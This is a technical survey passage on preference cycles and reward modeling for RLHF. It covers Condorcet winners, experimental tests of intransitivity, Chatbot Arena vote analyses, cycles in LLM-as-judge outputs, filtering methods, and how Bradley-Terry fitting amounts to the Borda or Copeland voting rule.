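People's opinions are usually more alike than random rankings. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) calls impartial culture, which assumes random rankings, highly unrealistic and cites an argument that it greatly underestimates how often Condorcet winners exist. Even under impartial culture, a Condorcet winner exists at least 63 percent of the time with seven options. The paper also reports simulations with a *spatial* model, in which voters and options are points in a space and voters prefer nearer options. With 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98 percent of the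 time for three options and 59 percent for 50. Condorcet winners are thus more common when opinions are structured, but they still become rarer as options are added.

Cycles appear to be rare in elections. In *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners*, Regenwetter and Grofman (1998) reconstructed possible voter preferences from seven sets of election data and found cycles in only one. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government reports that virtually all real-world elections have a Condorcet winner, and that voters' preferences in partisan elections largely follow a left-right spectrum.

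Such a spectrum can rule out cycles. Suppose the responses can be placed on a line, for example from shortest to longest. Preferences are *single-peaked* if each annotator has a favorite length and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority preferences then contain no cycles. *Condorcet cycles*, a page on a voting-reform website, cites his theorem as a reason to expect fewer cycles in real elections than in random ones.

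For the proof, let L, M and R be any three responses on the line, from left to right. No annotator with single-peaked preferences ranks M last, because anyone whose favorite is to the left of M prefers M to R, and anyone whose favorite is to the right prefers M to L. If there were a cycle in which L beats R and R beats M, some annotator would belong to both majorities, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That annotator would prefer L to R and R to M, and so would rank M last, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction.

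The ten annotators violate this condition. Four of them rank C last, four rank B last and two rank A last, so none of the three responses can be the middle one. Annotators who judge text only by its length may well have single-peaked preferences, but if they also care about accuracy and tone, there may be no single line on which all their preferences have one peak.

### Where a cycle matters

A cycle may also exclude the best response. In an example from Liu and colleagues, majorities of 51, 51 and 54 percent form a cycle among responses y₁, y₂ and y₃, but a fourth response, y₄, beats them with 53, 52 and 51 percent respectively. No score can represent all these majorities, but a score can still rank y₄ first. A Bradley-Terry model does so when fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair.

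More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no ties, responses divide into layers. Every response in a higher layer beats every response in a lower one, and each layer is either a single response or a set joined by a cycle through all its members. Scores can rank the layers correctly, as with the gourmets' two groups of dishes. When training a policy to give good responses, it often matters most whether the top layer is a single response, which is true exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. The slow decline in the probability of a winner is therefore more informative than the exponential rise in the probability of some cycle.

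Cycles may also be most likely among the strongest responses, because these are often close in quality. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that, under impartial culture, cycles become much more likely when all the pairwise votes are nearly tied. If independent coin flips decided each pair among three responses, two of the eight possible outcomes would be cycles, a probability of 25 percent.

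But cycles of near-ties do little damage. Suppose 52 percent of annotators prefer response A to B, 52 percent prefer B to C, and 52 percent prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three equal scores and predicts 50 percent for every pair. This adds only 0.0008 to the average loss per comparison, compared with 0.057 when the majorities are two thirds. Whichever response the model gives, only 52 percent of annotators would prefer the one that beats it. Dong and colleagues therefore count only cycles in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a chosen margin.

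### Responses that a reward model cannot distinguish

The theorems about cycles treat every response as a separate option, but a reward model must give the same score to responses with identical features. Dong and colleagues show the effect of this constraint by splitting the model's *excess loss*, the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of perfect predictions.

Let p be the actual preference probability for a pair of responses. Let p̃ be the average preference probability over all pairs that the features cannot distinguish from that one. Then

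excess loss = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(y′)))

The first part, the representation term, measures what is lost when different responses have the same features. The second, the agreement term, measures how far the scores are from matching the probabilities averaged over pairs with the same features. The split is exact because the reward model makes the same prediction for all such pairs, so it can match only their average probability. The representation term is zero if the features distinguish every response. If they distinguish none, every averaged probability is one half, and equal scores make the agreement term zero.

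Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses that beat one another in a loop, each with probability 2/3. Two yes-or-no features describe the responses: y₁ is (1, 0), y₂ is (0, 1) and y₃ is (1, 1). A reward model that uses only the first feature gives y₁ and y₃ the same score, so it predicts that y₁ beats y₃ 50 percent of the time, when the true figure is one third. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses but still cannot fit the cycle, because the true log-odds around the loop sum to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, while the log-odds from a scalar reward must sum to zero.

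In this example, the best prediction with either one or two features is 50 percent for every pair, which gives an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison of two different responses. Adding the second feature moves all of that loss from the representation term to the agreement term.

The ten annotators provide a less symmetrical case. Suppose a reward model's features do not distinguish A from C. Annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and C to B with probability 0.4, and a single score difference can match the average of 0.6 exactly. The agreement term is zero and the representation term is 0.064. If the features do distinguish A from C, the representation term disappears and the agreement term rises to 0.060. The fit is slightly better, even though the richer features reveal a cycle.

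Strong cycles are hard to hide without losing much other information. Suppose that each of the three majorities in a cycle is at least 60 percent. If the averaged probability for each pair is within 5 percentage points of the true one, the cycle remains, with majorities of at least 55 percent. To hide it, the features would have to distort at least one of the three probabilities by more than 5 points.

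Dong and colleagues ran experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers from the datasets Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench. They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and used pretrained language encoders to turn the items into numerical features. They then fitted one score to each group of items that the features could not distinguish. On all three datasets, the representation term fell and the agreement term rose as the number of features grew. The same happened with DPO's implicit scores.

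The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. But if a larger set of features includes all the information in a smaller one, any score based on the smaller set can also be computed from the larger one, so the best possible total loss cannot rise. Any increase must then come from how the scores were obtained. Dong and colleagues fitted the reward scores by gradient descent, which may have stopped short of the best fit. For DPO, they kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit scores within each group instead of refitting the policy to each set of features. The experiments are good evidence that richer features move misfit from the representation term to the agreement term, but weaker evidence that developers should prefer coarser features. They also do not measure how common cycles are, because preferences without a cycle, such as those of the group that ranked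 D, E and F, can have a large agreement term too.

Developers usually train the features and the score together. Dong and colleagues also analyze repeated rounds of this joint training, in which the mix of responses shifts toward higher-scoring ones after each round. They prove that neither the representation error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall from one round to the next. In a ten-round simulation, the representation error and the total excess loss both grew, while the agreement term rose or fell depending on the number of features. The process can settle only when all the responses left in the mix have the same score.

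## How often preferences run in cycles: the evidence

A dataset can contain cycles even if the preferences behind it do not. Suppose a person ranks A above B above C but picks the wrong option in 10 percent of choices. If the person compares each pair once, the three choices form a cycle 9 percent of the time. This rises to 19 percent if 25 percent of choices are wrong, and to 25 percent if every choice is a coin flip. Cycles are therefore evidence of intransitive preferences only if they occur more often than errors alone would produce them.

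The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far someone's preferences are from a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a person who compares options numbered 0 to 101 and prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Preferring option 0 to option 2 creates one cycle and preferring option 0 to option 101 creates 100, but in both cases reversing a single preference would restore the ranking.

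Apparent cycles can come from preferences that change between occasions, as well as from errors. In another of their examples, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. She teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearest to the room where she has just taught. On any given day she ranks the places by distance, so her preferences that day are consistent. The cycle comes from combining her choices across days, just as the ten annotators' cycle comes from combining the choices of different people.

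Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test for intransitivity with the *triangle inequality*, the lower bound from the previous section, which requires P(A ≻ C) to be at least P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − 1. Any mixture of rankings satisfies it, whether the rankings belong to different people or to one person on different days. The probabilities around a loop (A over B, B over C and C over A) can therefore add up to at most 2, a limit that the ten annotators just meet. An adviser who picked A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, but A over C only 70 percent of the time, would fail the test because the bound is 80 percent, even though her majority choices would follow the ranking A, B, C.

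Psychologists use this test to find out whether a person's preferences are ever intransitive. But a reward model that gives each response a single score cannot fit a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability two thirds. This is true whether the cycle comes from a person changing their mind, a divided group or a truly intransitive person. Evidence that individuals are consistent therefore does not, by itself, show that a single score can represent their choices.

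### Individuals choosing between gambles

The best-known evidence that individuals can have intransitive preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles in which the prize fell as the chance of winning rose. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Eighteen volunteers took a screening test, and Tversky kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitive choices. Each person compared all ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Tversky treated a gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that some people's preferences formed cycles.

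In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalyzed Tversky's data with a corrected statistical test and found that only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the 20 years before their own paper, but fewer than 25 of the reanalysis. When they applied the triangle inequality to the same data, six of the eight participants violated it in the raw numbers, but again only one did so significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that this one case may be due to chance, because Tversky had picked the participants for their inconsistency.

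They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, adding a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as movie rentals and paperback books. Each student compared every pair in each set 20 times, which produced 54 sets of choices. Two of these, both from the same student, violated the triangle inequality significantly. Counting cycles would have given very different results, because 12 of the sets that passed contained more cyclic triples than one of the two that failed.

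Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of intransitive preferences. To check that their test could detect intransitivity, they simulated 1,000 randomly chosen patterns of choice that violate the inequality, and the test rejected 77 percent of them. This makes widespread, strong intransitivity unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against mild intransitivity, because patterns drawn at random tend to violate the inequality by a wide margin.

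Other studies pool the choices of many people who each compare every pair once. Kenneth May's 1954 study, an early example, measured intransitivity by counting cyclic triples, as many later ones did. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed 107 pooled datasets, including May's. Twelve violated the triangle inequality, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the 5 percent threshold. This result supports reward models less than it seems to, because a divided population can pass the test even if its majority preferences form a cycle, as those of the ten annotators do.

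### Using response times to separate noise from preference

The triangle inequality can also fail when preferences are transitive. Suppose a person always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but chooses wrongly 5 percent of the time between A and B, 5 percent between B and C, and 25 percent between A and C. The probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15, above the inequality's limit of 2. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, 2023) use this kind of example to argue that choices alone cannot show whether preferences are transitive, and they propose using response times as well.

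Their method relies on the well-established finding that people choose faster when they prefer one option more strongly. In their model, a person comparing x and y has a momentary strength of preference that varies randomly around a fixed average. The person chooses x when it is positive and y when it is negative, and chooses faster the further it is from zero. The person truly prefers x if the average is positive. Choosing x most of the time does not prove that the average is positive, because a few strong preferences for y could outweigh many weak ones for x.

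Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that a person prefers x to y if, within every time limit, the person chooses x at least as often as y. Faster choices reflect stronger preferences, so under this condition preferences for x above any given strength are at least as common as preferences for y above that strength. The average preference therefore cannot favor y, however the noise is distributed. For example, if a person chooses x 14 times out of 20, the method shows a preference for x when x is ahead at every time limit, but it is inconclusive when the six choices of y were the six fastest.

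The adviser with three meeting places shows why this helps. She picks B over A only on the day she teaches next to B. If she ranks B first, C second and A last that day, her preference for B over A is stronger than her preference for A over B on the other two days. She should therefore choose B over A faster than she chooses A over B, so the method would not mistake her changing preferences for a cycle.

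Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people each made 960 choices; in the other, 30 people each made 200 choices in a brain scanner. In the first experiment, the method could determine every preference in 21 percent of the possible loops of gambles, and 19 percent of those loops were intransitive. In the second, it could do so in 54 percent of loops, of which 14 percent were intransitive. These intransitive loops make up very roughly 4 to 8 percent of all possible loops, including those where the method could not determine every preference.

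Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard the number of cycles they found as a lower bound, but sampling error could have produced some of them. The theorem assumes exact knowledge of how often and how fast a person makes each choice, and the experiments supplied at most a few dozen choices per pair. Both experiments also used gambles designed to provoke intransitivity. In the most common cycles, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize, which returned them to the first gamble. Comparisons of text could produce similar cycles if annotators overlook small differences in accuracy between similar responses but notice large ones, though experiments with gambles do not show that this happens.

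### Electorates

Cycles were rare in the election data described earlier, and chance can produce a cycle in a sample of voters that doesn't exist in the whole electorate. Regenwetter and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis showing that this is especially likely when pairwise votes are close to a tie. The low rate of cycles may not carry over to a large set of responses that differ in accuracy, length and tone, because elections usually have few candidates and voters often judge them on a left-right spectrum.

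### Votes on language models

Chatbot Arena provides far more data about language models. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) tested whether the votes fit a single score per model. The test started with 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing then used the Hodge decomposition to measure the cyclic part of the log-odds.

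The cyclic part accounted for 4.2 percent of the total. To test how much of this was chance, Xing fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and simulated new votes from them 2,000 times, with the same number of votes on each pair. Because the simulated votes come from scores, any cyclic part in them is sampling error. This cyclic part averaged 2.5 percent and reached 4.2 percent in fewer than one simulation in a hundred (p = 0.008).

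The Arena votes therefore depart from Bradley-Terry more than these simulations predict, but the departure is small. After a correction for sampling error, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits per comparison, or 0.0009 in the natural-log units used earlier. For the ten annotators, the loss is 0.060. The Arena loss of 0.0009 is close to the 0.0008 lost when majorities of 52 percent form a cycle.

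The result also depends on some of Xing's choices. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the p-value rose to 0.06, and adding pairs with few votes removed the significance altogether. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where the cyclic share was 8.1 percent against an expected 4.5 percent. Math prompts showed no excess, but the data were too sparse to confirm a difference between prompt types.

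Preferences can have a cyclic part even when majorities don't form a cycle, as the group that ranked D, E and F showed. Xing suggests that limited attention could produce the same pattern. In this account, the log-odds of choosing the better response equal the true difference in quality multiplied by the annotator's attention to it. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the difference between B and C is easy to see while A's advantages are hard to notice. Annotators might then prefer A to B and A to C 60 percent of the time, but B to C 88 percent of the time. Bradley-Terry ranks B above A even though the majority prefers the better response in every pair. The percentages are almost the same as for D, E and F, but they come from uneven attention instead of disagreement.

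In a larger Arena dataset of 1.8 million votes on 129 models, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*) found that votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the models' scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. To measure the effect, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied each pair's score difference by a factor that depends on how the two models are related. The factor was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab, compared with 1 for unrelated models. A smaller set of votes from a year later showed an effect in the same direction.

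Their explanation is that people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, which makes the better one easier to identify. In the newer data, similar wording predicted one-sided votes so well that knowing how the models were related added little. This fits poorly with Xing's account, because limited attention should make similar models harder to tell apart. People did declare ties more often between versions of a model (44 percent of votes) than between unrelated models (35 percent), which is some sign of that difficulty. But when they chose between versions, they agreed with one another more than the scores predicted.

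This effect creates no cycles, because multiplying a score difference by a positive number makes a majority larger or smaller but never reverses it. Correcting for the effect therefore barely changed the leaderboard. No model moved by more than 8 Elo points, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. Bakshi and colleagues also tested a more flexible model that can represent cycles by giving each language model four extra numbers. It reduced the prediction error on held-out votes by at most about 0.02 percent, and it did worse than plain scores on held-out pairs. If strong cycles were common among these language models, the flexible model should have done much better.

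Bakshi and colleagues also give a reason to treat Xing's p-value with caution. Xing's simulations assume that votes on a pair vary only as much as independent draws would. In the 1.8 million votes, the variation was 1.7 times as large. If changes in the mix of users or prompts caused the extra variation, a cyclic share of 4.2 percent would be less surprising. But badly fitting scores could also have caused it, so it does not overturn the result.

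### Responses to a single prompt

Both Arena studies compare language models across many prompts, while a reward model compares responses to one prompt. Combining prompts can create cycles. Suppose everyone ranks three language models A > B > C on coding prompts, B > C > A on math prompts and C > A > B on writing prompts. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A on two thirds of prompts each, which is a cycle even though no single prompt has one. Combining prompts can also hide cycles, because cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts cancel out.

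Ordinary preference data rarely show whether people's choices among responses to one prompt form a cycle, because each response typically appears in only one comparison. The contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues judged up to nine responses at once, but they ranked them, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle. A direct test would need many people to compare every pair among at least three responses. About 100 votes per pair are needed to distinguish a 60 percent majority clearly from an even split, so even one prompt with three responses would need about 300 votes.

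Bakshi and colleagues report a related result on human comparisons of summaries. When the same language model had written both summaries, votes were 1.17 times as one-sided as the scores implied. This hints that the additive assumption can fail for responses to the same prompt as well as for models. However, the effect did not appear in an analysis of only the training portion of the data, and it concerns the size of majorities, not cycles.

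### AI judges

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, and an AI judge can cheaply compare every pair of responses to a prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models from 2023 as judges on instructions from AlpacaEval. For each instruction, the judge compared responses from three language models. It saw each pair twice in each order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the results.

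With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive on 4 to 8 percent of instructions, depending on which three models had written the responses. The rate was highest when the models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was 21 to 23 percent, close to the 25 percent that coin flips would produce. GPT-3.5-Turbo was largely responding to the order of the responses. On more than 96 percent of instructions, swapping the order reversed at least one of its preferences.

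GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where none of its preferences depended on the order of the responses, so order does not fully explain them. Asking it to reason before answering reduced the effect of order but made cycles more common. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when responses are close in quality. However, when its preferences among 20 language models were averaged across prompts, they contained no cycles. Cycles on single prompts can therefore disappear when the prompts are combined, so the Arena results cannot rule them out.

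Newer judges still produce cycles. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several judges compare all six pairs among four responses to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models. The share of prompts with a cycle ranged from 5.0 percent for GPT-5.2 to 8.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2, although another passage of the paper gives 6.7 percent as the maximum. A judge with a perfectly transitive ranking would produce cycles at the same rates if it made independent errors on only 1.7 to 2.9 percent of comparisons. Real errors are probably more frequent but concentrated on responses of similar quality, where swapping two neighbors in the ranking creates no cycle.

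*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher figure, 68 percent for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, because it counts differently. The figure is the share of responses, out of seven per question, that belong to any intransitive cluster. The paper also records a tie whenever the judge's preference depends on the order of the responses, and a tie can link responses into a cluster. Suppose the judge prefers A to B but ties both with C. There is no cycle of strict preferences, and C may lie between A and B, but all three responses count as intransitive.

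| Judge | Responses compared | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Instructions with intransitive preferences | 4–8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | Instructions with intransitive preferences | 21–23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | Prompts with at least one cycle | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | Prompts with at least one cycle | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 7 | Responses in an intransitive cluster, with ties as links | 68% |

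### Filtering cycles or keeping them

Yu and colleagues and *Voting with the Graph* both treat cycles as errors to remove. Yu and colleagues identified intransitive clusters in a judge's preferences, ranked the responses in each cluster by number of wins, and discarded the judgments that contradicted the ranking, which removed about 20 percent of the data. A small language model trained as a judge on the filtered data had an intransitivity rate of 51 percent, compared with 64 percent when trained on all the data. Removing a random 20 percent had little effect, so the improvement did not come merely from using less data.

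The published version, *ELSPR* (2026), adds a check against human judgment. The AI judge agreed with people on 80.6 percent of the pairs that the filter kept but on only 51.2 percent of those it discarded, which is close to chance. This is the best evidence that filtering mostly removes errors.

People also agreed with one another less on the discarded pairs (34.4 percent) than on the others (52.6 percent). The paper takes this as a sign that the discarded pairs are inherently ambiguous. But annotators also disagree when they hold firm but different preferences, and an agreement rate cannot distinguish the two cases. Filtering out contested pairs could therefore remove the clearest evidence that the population is divided.

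*Voting with the Graph* applies a similar filter during reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the method orders the responses by wins minus losses, deletes the judgments that contradict the order, and computes rewards from the rest. One language model trained this way scored 52.9 on the benchmark Arena-Hard, up from 49.1 before training. A version trained on unfiltered pairwise preferences scored 51.6, and one whose rewards came from Elo ratings scored 52.0, with a margin of error of about one point. Most of the gain on this benchmark may therefore come from training on pairwise comparisons, not from deleting the contradictory ones.

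*Voting with the Graph* argues for deletion on the grounds that judgments involved in many cycles are more likely to be wrong. This follows from its noise model, in which a true ranking exists and random errors disturb it. Under that assumption every cycle must contain an error, so the model cannot be used to show that real cycles are errors.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always preferred the longer response would never produce a cycle, so no filter of this kind would detect its bias. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, intransitivity fell sharply, but agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent.

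Whether to filter out cyclic preferences depends largely on whose they are. A single AI judge's cycles cannot come from disagreement between people. If the judge reverses its answer when given the same pair again or in a different order, the developer loses little by discarding that answer. A cycle that persists over many repetitions is harder to dismiss as random error, though it may still reflect a flaw in how the judge compares responses.

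Filtering out cycles can falsify data from a group of people. No ranking fits all of the ten annotators' majorities, so a filter has to remove at least one majority. Suppose it deletes the six labels that favor C over A. The cycle is gone, but the four remaining labels on that pair now show unanimous support for A, even though six of the ten annotators prefer C and none of them made a mistake.

Developers could collect better evidence. Repeating some comparisons with the same annotator would show how often people contradict themselves, and recording who made each choice would show whether a cycle comes from stable differences between people. Response times could help to identify close calls. Xing analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference,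 but response times varied with it. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging bars is much simpler than judging text, but annotation platforms typically record response times already.

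## The voting rule inside a reward model

When annotators disagree, fitting one score to each response combines their conflicting preferences into a single ranking. This makes reward modeling a kind of election, in which the labels are the votes, the responses are the candidates and the scores are the result. Developers rarely choose the voting rule explicitly. It follows from the loss function, how they prepare the labels, and which responses the annotators compare.

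### Ranking by average win rate

Suppose that annotators compare every pair equally often, and that each response has its own score, which training can adjust freely. Raising r(y) slightly changes the average loss on comparisons between y and another response z at a rate of

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)

This is the predicted probability that y wins minus the actual one. At the best fit, no small change to r(y) reduces the loss, so these differences add up to zero over all the responses compared with y:

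Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y ≻ z), where both sums run over z

The best scores therefore reproduce every response's total win rate exactly, even if they get every individual pair wrong.

The ranking follows from this equation. If a comparison of y with itself counts as half a win on both sides, the sums cover the same responses for every y. The left side then depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it, so a response with a larger total on the right has a higher r(y). Dividing that total by the number of responses gives the *Borda score*, the probability that an annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent rule for elections in the 18th century.

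*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved the result for RLHF. The equation is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it before Bradley and Terry. A best fit does not always exist, because no finite score is high enough for a response that wins every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a best fit that still ranks responses by Borda score.

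For the ten annotators, the 12 wins for A, 10 for C and 8 for B give total win rates of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. With C's score fixed at zero, B's score is the negative of A's, because A's win rate is as far above the average as B's is below it. The equation for A is then σ(r(A)) + σ(2r(A)) = 1.2, which gives scores of about +0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

| Pair | Actual preference probability | Fitted probability |
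|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The fit reverses two of the three majorities, including the one for C over A, and understates the third. It is off by 0.17 on every pair. With three responses, the errors must be equal in size because the fit has to match each response's total wins. Whatever it takes away from A's wins over B, it must add to A's wins over C, and the same applies to B's and C's wins.

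### When the majority's first choice loses

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable responses over those with strong but narrower support. The classic criticism is that it rewards blandness. This tendency explains why the fit puts E above the Condorcet winner D in the group that ranked D, E and F, where only one annotator ranks E last and four rank D last.

Even with this failure, a Condorcet winner can never come last when annotators compare every pair equally often. The average Borda score of all the responses is then one half, and a Condorcet winner scores higher because it beats every other response more than half the time. By the same reasoning, a response that loses to every other response by a majority can never come first.

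Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Five annotators in this group rank the responses in the order D, E, F. If two of them falsely say they prefer F to E, E's total falls from 13 wins to 11, and their favorite, D, comes first with 12. To do this deliberately, annotators would need to know roughly how others vote. Dai and Fleisig consider such strategic voting less of a concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and RLHF produces a set of scores rather than a single winner.

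### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the loss, for example by recording only the majority's choice when several annotators judge the same pair. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems use this step, which treats the minority's votes as noise.

Recording only the majority's choice changes every preference probability above one half to 1 and every one below it to 0. The same equation applies, but a response's total win rate is now the number of other responses it beats by a majority. Ranking responses by this number is called the *Copeland rule*. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to majority labels gives exactly this ranking.

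| Group | All labels: total win rates (Borda) | Majority labels: number of majority wins (Copeland) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A 1.2, C 1.0, B 0.8 | 1 each |
| D, E, F | E 1.3, D 1.2, F 0.5 | D 2, E 1, F 0 |

A reward model trained on every annotator's labels ranks responses by Borda score, and one trained on majority labels ranks them by majority wins. The two rules can disagree even without a preference cycle, as with D, E and F, so reward models do not always find Copeland winners. Both results assume that each response has its own score.

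A Condorcet winner has more majority wins than any other response, so the Copeland rule always puts it first. When the majority preferences form a cycle, as with the ten annotators, the rule gives all three responses the same score. The best policy under the KL penalty is then the starting policy, so the response the language model gave most often before fine-tuning remains its most common one.

Majority labels also hide how close the vote was, so D's six-to-four win over E looks the same as a unanimous one. In that group, the majority labels agree perfectly with a ranking, so a larger gap between the scores always reduces the loss. The gap's final size depends on the penalty on large scores or on when training stops, not on the annotators.

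### The effect of which responses are compared

The Borda score measures a response against a randomly drawn alternative, so it depends on where the alternatives come from. In RLHF, they usually come from the language model, which produces some responses more often than others. If both responses in each comparison come from the model, the ones it produces most often count for more in every Borda score. The table shows this effect for the ten annotators, whose preferences stay the same.

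| Share of samples (A, B, C) | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 | A |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.57 | C |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.43 | A |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 | B |

Any of the three responses can come first, depending on the mix of samples they are compared against. When most samples are A, C comes first because it does well against A. When the mix is 20 percent A, 20 percent B and 60 percent C, all three tie with an average win rate of 0.5. That mix is the group's *maximal lottery*, a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average.

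This dependence could make repeated training unstable. Suppose a developer trains the policy to give mostly the top-scoring response, draws new samples from it, and refits the scores. When the policy mostly gives A, C scores highest. When it mostly gives C, B scores highest, and when it mostly gives B, A scores highest again. Training could cycle indefinitely, with each new reward model correctly giving the top score to the Borda winner for its own data.

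### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often express the same answer in several ways, which can shift the result just as uneven sampling does. Suppose the ten annotators also judge three paraphrases of C, voting on each as they do on C and splitting evenly between any two versions. Four of the six responses are now versions of C. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, B's Borda score is 0.52, C's is 0.50 and A's is 0.48. B has moved from last place to first, although no annotator has changed their mind.

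Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that would rule this out. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, when a response close enough to an existing one is added, the two receive nearly equal scores and no existing response's score changes by more than a chosen tolerance. The definition assumes that annotators' rewards vary smoothly with a response's features and that the data reflect the true preference probabilities. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley-Terry fit, with a penalty on large scores, lacks this property.

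Their repair weights each response by how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a feature space, and a response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of both responses. In their example, the space is a unit square, and three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response at (0.9, 1), a near-duplicate of the third, gives the weights below.

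| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two near-duplicates have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the original had alone, and the other weights barely change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones. The weighted fit ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which a win over an unusual response counts for more than a win over one of many similar responses.

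Procaccia and colleagues also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. A standard reward model gave descriptions of romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data, art came first. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores in both cases. They designed the experiment to show that the problem can occur, and caution that it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in practice or how often they cause harm.

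The weights make the result stable but not neutral. Halpern and colleagues note that someone still has to choose the features, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. If A and B had equal weights and C represented more than 60 percent of the space, B would come first even without any paraphrases.

### Choosing from more than two responses

Similar responses can cause a different problem when annotators pick a favorite from a list of more than two. The usual extension of Bradley-Terry to lists makes the probability of choosing response y proportional to exp(r(y)). It assumes *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which here means that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on the list. This differs from Arrow's condition of the same name, which is about how a group ranks two options.

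Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that choices between texts violate this assumption because many texts are practically equivalent. Suppose half of people prefer dogs to cats, so half choose "dog" when the options are "dog" and "cat". Adding "feline" as a third option should not change that, but a model that gives all three words equal scores predicts that only a third of people will choose "dog".

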